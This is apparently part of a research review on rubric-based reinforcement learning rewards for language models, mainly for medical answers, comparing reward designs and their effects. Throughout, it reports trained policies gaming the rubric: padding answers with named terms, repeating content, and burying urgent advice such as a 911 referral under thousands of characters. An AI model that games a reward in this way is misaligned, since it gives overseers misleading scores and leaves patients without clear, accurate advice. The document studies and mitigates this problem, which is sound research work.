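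The education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in a 2009 paper, *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, that a teacher's overall judgment of a piece of work can conflict with the total from a list of criteria. The teacher may also notice an important strength or flaw that no criterion on the list covers. A teacher can then depart from the total, but a training judge that returns only a verdict on each criterion cannot record the flaw.

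### Judges with and without the rubric

To see whether this conflict arises in training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. The same three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it.

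The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column of the table comes from a repeat on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
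| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved on both sets of questions. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner under both methods. A likely reason these judges were less critical of the trained model is that its answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts. HealthBench's more balanced criteria can't be the reason, because these judges never saw the criteria.

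The pattern of gains is consistent with the policy learning to collect easy points. It met 60.4% of the criteria that required a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%, but only 33.7% of those that required a specific statement, up from 21.1%. Across all presence-based criteria, the rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't train a second policy on a more balanced rubric.

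It is also unclear whether training made the policy's claims less reliable. When the policy met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to contain more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of wrong claims hardly changed. The rating scale for factual correctness gave a 5 to an answer with one or two errors and a 3 to one with three or four. An answer with one error in 10 claims would therefore get a 5, while an answer with three errors in 30 claims would get a 3, even though their error rates are the same. The lower rating isn't unreasonable, because a patient who reads the longer answer encounters more false statements, but it doesn't show that the model's claims are less reliable.

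In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger reversal with the same 7-billion-parameter policy and medical prompts but a different training judge. They measured coverage and precision, which they define as the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

| Medical answers | Before training | After training on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 22.6% | 35.7% |
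| Precision | 46.6% | 25.5% |
| Average length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 |

When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the original in only 3.1% of comparisons. On science prompts, where answers grew to less than twice their original length, it preferred the trained model in 38.6%.

The trained model lengthened one answer by repeating itself. Asked whether allergies could cause a cough and which medicine might help, it answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started again with more detail. It did this several times, listing the same antihistamines each time. In a physics example, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force field as 2π, then added a verification step that wrongly described the field as conservative, which would make the work zero, but kept its original answer. Extra text like this gives the model more chances to meet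 a criterion, and a mistake in it lowers the score only if the rubric happens to penalise that mistake.

Ryu and colleagues increased the weight on absence-based criteria, but the trained model's win rate rose only to 8.5%, which suggests that too little weight was not the main problem. More numerous criteria can also outweigh those that address the problem. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chat prompts and tracked different kinds of criteria separately. The total score rose throughout training, while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell.

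### More coverage, less appropriate advice

The judges in those comparisons had to weigh several qualities at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead compares two sets of physician-written criteria from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. For example, an emergency referral has to be clear and easy to find.

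The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the RubricHub medical prompts with the additive score, and used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge in testing. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in every run. In a separate set of runs, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 updates.

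The shortest prompts give the clearest cases. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." Two physician criteria apply. The answer must recommend care with suitable urgency, without burying the referral in text. It must also either ask for the missing details that decide whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge found that it met neither criterion. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

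The policy doesn't seem to have lost much medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its score fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored almost the same as before training. The larger problem is that the policy's answers include material that makes the advice a patient needs harder to find.

### Changing one thing in an answer

If the additive score rewards this behavior, it should do so even before any training. For each of 300 clinical cases, the researchers edited the untrained model's answer in several ways and recorded how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

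| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unjustified high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

Rewording the answer should not change its score, so changes of about one point are within the judge's noise. By that standard, deleting the key advice does not measurably lower the score. An answer that loses its key advice and gains the name of a drug or disease would score about six points higher, if the two effects simply add up.

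Compensation alone doesn't explain why the deletion lowers the score so little. If a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, failing one lowers the score by 3.3 points. A loss of 0.9 suggests that in most cases the deletion changed no verdict. The rubric may have had no criterion for the advice, the judge may not have credited it before the deletion, or a trace of it elsewhere in the answer may have earned the credit. Mistakes by the judge may also account for some of the 7.3 points, because the reward came from the small model used in training, and a stricter judge might have refused credit for a bare name.

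### Why medicine suffers most and writing improves

The same researchers trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing. To compare them, they scored 200 answers in each field on four fixed criteria: addressing the main request first, suiting the user's situation, omitting unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated two of the edits on answers from each field. Finally, they asked two judges, who had no rubric, to choose between the trained and untrained models.

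| Field | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested detail | Change in appropriateness after training | Untrained model preferred: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred: GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

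The last two columns leave out ties and cases where the judge changed its mind when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

Medical rubrics reward both naming the right concept and elaborating, and appropriateness fell most in medicine. Science criteria often require work such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, so naming the right concept often earns nothing. It left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. But the model trained on science could still gain reward by elaborating, and the appropriateness of its answers fell too.

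This explanation doesn't work for writing. Its rubrics reward extra detail more than those for science or dialogue do, yet its appropriateness rose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't settle why, but suggests that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. A follow-up test found no clear effect of where the material went. Another possibility is that people often want more detail in a story, whereas the parent of a sick child wants to know what to do. The untrained model also scored lowest on appropriateness in writing, at 38.9, which left it the most room to improve there.

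The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and include penalties, while those in the other fields average 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. Because the form of the rubric varied with the subject and there were only four fields, the researchers couldn't tell which mattered more.

The two judges' disagreement about science shows that an answer can fall in appropriateness without becoming worse overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though the answers it preferred almost never met the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material. It rated the added completeness as worth the length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model despite its lower appropriateness.

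### Is it only length, or the judges?

Length could explain the trained medical policy's low appropriateness score. Its answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000 before training, and physicians' criteria against buried advice penalise long answers by design. But a version of the policy whose answers were 42% shorter scored almost as low. Those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original length, so it is unclear how much of the drop in appropriateness would remain at equal length.

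How far appropriateness fell depended heavily on the judge. It roughly halved under DeepSeek-V4-Pro (from 54.1 to 26.0) and GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4), but fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. Doubao-lite accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 27.5% of the physician criteria for the untrained model and on about 45% for the trained one. The two judges seem to differ on whether advice still counts when the reader has to search for it.

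A comparison with physicians somewhat supports the harsher verdict. On a separate set of answers that physicians had graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with their grades, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57. The trained policy's very long answers may fall into that category.

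A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges that an answer listing many items and getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. Ryu and colleagues reused these instructions in their main comparisons, then tried different instructions on some policies whose rewards combined coverage with checks for unwanted content. One policy's win rate against the original model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both policies wrote answers of about 6,700 characters. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the plain coverage policy with the new instructions, so its 3.1% win rate might also have risen a lot.

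Human readers could help settle which instructions are closer to what patients want, but none of these studies asked people to compare complete answers from the trained and untrained models.

### Small policies and cautious answers

All the policies in these comparisons had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger policy would meet the hard criteria more often, which should weaken the advantage of the easy ones. In the simplified dose calculation, raising the policy's success rate on the dose from 2% to 50% increases the pull toward the correct dose from about 0.01 to 0.125, which is more than the pull toward the other four criteria combined.

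No such improvement appeared between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5, slightly more than the smaller model's. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but they used them to study mistakes by the judge and report no comparison without a rubric. A more capable policy might still pad its answers, because the rubric doesn't penalize unnecessary material.

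Training on rubrics can leave a small model better than it started, even if it later loses part of its gain. In the chat study by Xia and colleagues, the model's score on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8 and then averaged 67.4 late in training. Similar runs on science and medical prompts also raised its scores on GPQA-Diamond, ResearchQA and HealthBench, although the last two use rubrics themselves.

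One doubt remains about the untrained medical model's high score. A short reply that tells the user to see a doctor can satisfy many of the appropriateness criteria while giving little other help, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that the untrained model scored well partly because its answers were conservative. A worried parent might reasonably want more help. On this view, some of the fall from 54.1 resulted from attempts to give more useful answers.

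But a model can say more without scoring lower on appropriateness. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate answers supplied with the RubricHub data, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. The model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and its HealthBench coverage rose from 26.1 to 35.1. Fine-tuning on answers selected by rubric score therefore didn't cause the collapse that came from training a policy to raise the same kind of score.

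## Ways of combining criteria that protect correctness

To limit the fall in appropriateness, a developer can keep the rubric and change how the verdicts on its criteria combine into a reward. The options range from a simple sum, where each criterion earns its points separately, to an all-or-nothing rule, where missing one criterion removes all credit.

### Four rules for the dose question

Answers A and B in the table come from the earlier example. A is the bare "300 mg", and B is the thorough answer with the wrong dose. Answer C, "20 × 15 = 300 mg", gives the right dose and shows a calculation.

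| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No credit unless the dose is right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups: {dose, calculation} and {interval, maximum, other medicines} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The rule in the second row is a gate, a condition that removes other credit when it fails. This gate scores both right answers above B. The all-or-nothing rule scores all three answers the same, so GRPO learns nothing from them.

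The last row uses conjunctive scoring, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. C's lead over B grows from 0.2 to 0.4, because B's calculation no longer earns points without the right dose. But A now scores below B, because it loses its 5 points for leaving out a calculation the parent didn't need. A badly chosen group can therefore rank a worse answer above a better one.

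Gates can remove the partial credit that was the main reason for using a rubric on hard prompts. If all eight answers in a group give the wrong dose, for example, they all score 0.

A gate also doesn't stop the policy from trading accuracy for other credit. Let p be the chance of a right dose, w the dose's share of the weight and q the average share of the other credit that the policy earns. If the policy earns that credit equally often with right and wrong doses, its expected score is

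$$p\,\big(w + (1-w)\,q\big)$$

In the earlier example of short, accurate answers and long, less accurate ones, the dose had 60% of the weight. With a gate, the short answers average 0.63 and the long ones 0.70, so training still favors the less accurate style. The short answers average higher only if the dose has more than 70% of the weight, compared with more than 79% under the plain sum.

HERO's narrow reward bands largely avoid both problems, since they leave little other credit to trade for and still rank the wrong answers.

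### An answer reward and a veto

Another way to give correctness more weight is to reward it separately. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, did this for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven criteria for each of 50,248 questions, and the reward was

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{rubric}}$$

Here r_answer is 1 if a judge finds that the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and r_rubric is the additive score on the positive criteria. Other criteria describe pitfalls, such as a likely misreading of a chart. If the judge finds one of these errors, the response loses both its answer credit and its rubric credit. This kind of gate, triggered by a particular fault, is a veto.

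With this formula, Answer A would score 0.75 and Answer B 0.25. The dose counts in both halves of the reward, so it has 75% of the weight. Without a veto, every right answer would therefore outscore every wrong one. If "advises a double dose after a missed one" were a pitfall, an answer with the right dose and this advice would score 0, less than Answer B. That may be reasonable for dangerous advice, but a good answer would also lose all its credit if the judge wrongly reported the pitfall.

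The researchers compared three rewards on four tests of general and academic questions about images.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Released model, before the team's own training | 67.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.93 |
| Then GRPO on the answer reward | 66.25 |
| Then GRPO on answer and rubric, as one total | 67.74 |
| Then GRPO on answer and rubric, with separate credit for each criterion | 68.04 |

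Adding the rubric raised scores by 1.5 to 1.8 points over the answer reward alone. But the team's fine-tuning had first lowered the released model's score by 2.7 points, so the best version finished only 0.4 points above the released model. The improvement was clearer on seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, where the average rose from 58.56 to 62.45. Most of that gain came from the answer reward, which reached 61.94 without the rubric.

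In the last version, the training algorithm normalizes each criterion separately, as GDPO does. It also applies a criterion's advantage only up to the sentence the judge cited as evidence. A wrong dose stated before the warning about other medicines therefore still gets credit for the warning.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Each result comes from one seed, and the main rubric run used batches of 192 questions while the answer-only run used 480. None of the three rewards isolates the veto, so its contribution is unknown. The rubric judge receives only the answer and the criterion, without the image, so it can't detect criteria that misdescribe the image.

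### Credit that depends on another criterion

A veto removes all of an answer's credit, but some failures undermine only part of it. For example, an answer's use of evidence deserves less credit if its facts are wrong, but its clear formatting is still useful. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a way to record such dependencies. They use "false credit propagation" to mean rewarding or penalizing an answer when the condition that would justify doing so is absent.

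The GEAR method adds a graph to each rubric before training. The graph links criteria to the conditions they depend on, and each link has a retention factor λ, the share of a criterion's credit that remains if the condition fails. A criterion keeps 60% of its credit if a weak prerequisite fails, 20% if a strong one fails, and none if the condition on a third kind of link, called activation, fails. An activation link would suit a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer, which should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

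If the judge gives criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where Pa(i) is the set of conditions that criterion i depends on. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with adjusted scores in place of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose the right dose is a strong prerequisite for the calculation and a weak one for the interval and the daily maximum, while the warning about other medicines does not depend on it. Answer B then keeps 0.4 points out of 2 for the calculation, 0.6 points each for the interval and the maximum, and the full point for the warning. Its score falls from 0.5 to 0.26, while A's stays at 0.5. Setting every λ to 1 would restore the plain sum, and setting every λ to 0 would create a hard gate.

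Lv and colleagues trained two models with the plain sum, hard gates and GEAR. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Model and reward | HealthBench, 500 questions | WritingBench | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
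| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gates | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum in all six comparisons. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when the judge is unreliable, because one false verdict on a condition cancels the credit for everything that depends on it. GEAR keeps some of that credit, and they report that it still removed 96.5% of the unjustified credit the plain sum allowed.

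HealthBench and WritingBench also grade answers against lists of criteria, so these gains don't show that people judging without a list would prefer the answers. GEAR needs a correct graph for every prompt. If the graph wrongly made the calculation a prerequisite for the dose, Answer A would lose most of its credit, much as it did under the two-group rule.

### Grouping criteria by stage of the task

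*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a method called ProRubric, which groups criteria instead of linking individual ones. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria in a typical rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For deciding how urgently a patient needs care, the stages are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.

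Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The clause covers mistakes that no individual criterion mentions. The judge reads the description and gives the group one verdict, and that verdict carries the combined weight of the group's criteria.

Leaving out the failure clauses, the reward for groups I₁ to I_K with weights W₁ to W_K is

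$$r = \frac{\sum_{k} W_k \prod_{j \in I_k} c_j}{\sum_{k} W_k}$$

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. For a penalty criterion, cⱼ is 1 if the answer avoids the fault. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability pⱼ, the value of improving on criterion i in group k is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_{l} W_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

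The product is the chance that the answer meets the other criteria in the group. Meeting an easy criterion therefore earns little reward if the policy usually fails a harder one in the same group.

The policy in the earlier example gives the right dose 2% of the time and meets each of the other criteria 30% of the time. Under the plain sum, showing a calculation ten percentage points more often raises the average score by 0.02. If the calculation shares a group with the dose, the same change adds only 0.0014. Getting the dose right ten percentage points more often adds 0.05 under the plain sum and 0.021 with the two groups.

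Grouping criteria improves the balance between hard and easy ones but weakens the signal. In the log-odds version of this calculation, grouping reduces the combined pull toward the four easier criteria from almost 11 times the pull toward the right dose to about 5 times. It also reduces the pull toward the right dose, from about 0.01 to 0.004. If all five criteria formed one group, only about one answer in 6,000 would earn any reward.

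Compensation also remains possible between groups. Answer B still earned 0.3 for its second group, despite the wrong dose.

The researchers repeated their edits to the untrained model's medical answers to see how the new rules would change the reward. The verbatim version groups the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Verbatim groups | ProRubric |
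|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unjustified high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed most of the reward for just naming things. Only ProRubric, with its failure clauses, clearly penalized the needless test, but even it took off only 2.2 points out of 100 when an answer lost its most important advice.

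### How much the grouping helped

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts with each reward, averaged three runs, and measured appropriateness and coverage as before.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
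| One holistic score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Verbatim grouping recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the plain sum. It left the wording of the criteria unchanged, so this is good evidence that how a reward combines criteria can contribute to the collapse. ProRubric did slightly better and also had higher coverage than the plain sum.

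However, the holistic score, which is implicit aggregation of the original checklist, did as well as ProRubric without needing groups. Its results also varied less between runs, from 36.6 to 36.8, compared with 34.5 to 39.8 for ProRubric. An 8-billion-parameter policy reached 47.6 with the holistic score, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the plain sum.

Requiring the response to meet every criterion in a group doesn't seem to be necessary either. When the judge could instead award each group no credit, one third, two thirds or full credit, appropriateness was almost the same as with yes-or-no verdicts. In all the successful rewards, the judge considers several criteria together before giving credit. The researchers therefore don't claim that all-or-nothing credit for a group is better than partial credit.

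The version with one group came closest to a binary reward. It matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, perhaps because in 63% to 66% of its sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward.

The simpler methods did less well in science, where verbatim grouping, holistic scoring and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers think that joining several unchanged criteria overloads the judge when the criteria require full derivations. In dialogue, holistic scoring again did nearly as well as ProRubric.

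None of these medical policies gave answers as appropriate as the untrained model's. For the feverish baby, ProRubric's policy cut its reply to 5,300 characters and met both physician criteria, but its answers were still, on average, more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When two judges compared the policies' answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in 67% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

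GPT-5.6-luna also scored ProRubric slightly lower on appropriateness than verbatim grouping (20.3 against 22.4), though it scored both well above the plain sum (14.4). DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the main results, which could have biased those results. When another model wrote the groups, appropriateness was 38.1, compared with 39.8 for the matching original run, so this bias is probably small.

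Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, ProRubric averaged 46.9, compared with 45.6 for the plain sum. It scored lower than the plain sum on ResearchQA, where broad coverage is the goal.

### Length, weights and staying close to the original model

The policy with 42% shorter answers, mentioned earlier, reached only 27.1 for appropriateness, which suggests that shorter answers or better weights would not have fixed the plain sum without grouping. In a separate test, the ProRubric and plain-sum policies wrote new answers under the same limit of 2,048 tokens. A judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the decided medical pairs and 79% of the decided science pairs, so its advantage didn't depend on allowing very long answers.

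The researchers also reweighted the criteria. They tripled the value of those tagged as critical, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and gave needless tests a negative weight. Appropriateness fell slightly, to 25.3. But only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones only about 38% of the positive weight, less than the majority needed to outweigh the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that larger weights would help.

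They also varied the penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model. The coefficient in the table sets the strength of the penalty.

| Coefficient | Plain sum: appropriateness | Plain sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

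With the plain sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to leave the policy close to the untrained model. A moderate penalty worked better with ProRubric. With the penalty set to 0.01, the ProRubric model's answers averaged 4,900 characters, and it kept nearly half of its coverage gain while losing only 6 points of appropriateness.

Before these runs, the researchers set a target that required ProRubric to lead by at least 10 points at 0.005 and another that required a lead of at least 5 at 0.04. It met the first with a lead of 11.1 points but missed the second with a lead of 4.3. At 0.04, the stronger setting, neither policy had moved far enough from the original for the choice of reward to matter much.

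### Scoring a random part of the rubric

All these methods reward the same criteria throughout training. If a policy finds a template that satisfies "well organized", it can earn that credit on every prompt that includes the criterion. To make such templates less reliable, *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of the criteria at each update. It keeps at least three and uses the same selection for every answer in a group. The judge still grades the full list, so the method needs no extra grading.

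The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, trained the policy with rewards from GPT-4o-mini. To check whether the policy was improving, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade its answers to questions outside the training data every 20 updates.

Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter medical policy graded by Claude on the difficult part of HealthBench reached its highest score, 31.2%, after about 240 updates. Its score from Claude then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Claude being consistently stricter wouldn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, but this test can't rule out that Claude's errors changed as the answers changed.

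The next table gives Claude's scores in percent. The last three columns are averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Policy size and test | Best score, no dropout | Later score, no dropout | Later score, 30% dropout | Later score, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
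| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than any of the later averages. A developer who could identify the peak would therefore do better to stop there than to continue with dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't afford a strong judge to find the peak.

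The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. The largest, 3.0 points, comes from the 4-billion-parameter policy at 50% dropout. The team trained this version twice, and the other run scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Most of the other results come from single runs. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter policy are larger, at 6 to 7 points, and training with dropout still gave higher scores there when training continued for two full passes through the data.

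Removing too much of the rubric seemed to lower performance. At 60% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy had a medical score of 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 it reached with no dropout.

Dropout gives the most important criterion no special protection. A 50% dropout rate would keep three of the dose rubric's five criteria at each update. The right dose would be among them in three of every five updates on average, and Answer A would then outscore B. In the other updates, B would score 1 and A would score 0. *Rubric Dropout* mentions the possibility of never dropping certain criteria but doesn't test it.

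There is a related problem in the mathematics. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves the average advantage unchanged except for its scale, but adds noise. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the variance of answer i's advantage is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ki}^2$$

where δ_ki is the answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. The noise is largest when an advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. This makes it harder to exploit a single shortcut, but a bare correct dose has the same profile. In a group containing only A and B, the dose criterion would supply 78% of the noise.

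### Near-duplicates and variable weights

Model-written rubrics often reward the same thing several times, so dropping one criterion may have little effect. One rubric is for a medical question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Several of its 16 criteria overlap in what they require about the age range. If three criteria check the same thing, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight.

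Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so overlapping requirements would disappear together half the time. In the reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. For the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, however, block dropout scored higher in the later pair of runs (25.9 to 23.1) but lower in the earlier pair (25.1 to 26.2).

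Another approach, POW3R, changes the weights during training, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ because those criteria help GRPO distinguish between the answers. In the same medical experiment, it scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights. The researchers suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit the criteria on which answers differ. They tested a simplified version that adjusts the weights immediately for each group instead of smoothing them over time, so the original method might do better.

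### Adding what the rubric left out

Dropping or reweighting criteria can't penalize a fault the rubric doesn't cover. A developer can look for such faults during training and add criteria for them. The online elicitation method mentioned earlier does this by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference model and turning the differences into criteria. For the dose question, the comparison might show that recent answers put the dose after two pages on fever, which could become a criterion that the dose come first.

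The medical experiments with Qwen3-4B show how much effect one added criterion can have. The researchers added the same item to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This item made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the extra criterion | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
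| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding this item to the plain sum helped about as much as grouping the original criteria, and coverage didn't fall. The gains from changing the criteria and from changing how they are combined were largely additive. But the item covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria used in the test, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* excludes it from ProRubric.

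The judge also applied the new criterion unreliably. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those verdicts and found 52% unjustified. Padding the answers with rubric terms raised the failure rate to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. The criterion therefore discouraged padding much more than it protected the advice the patient needed.
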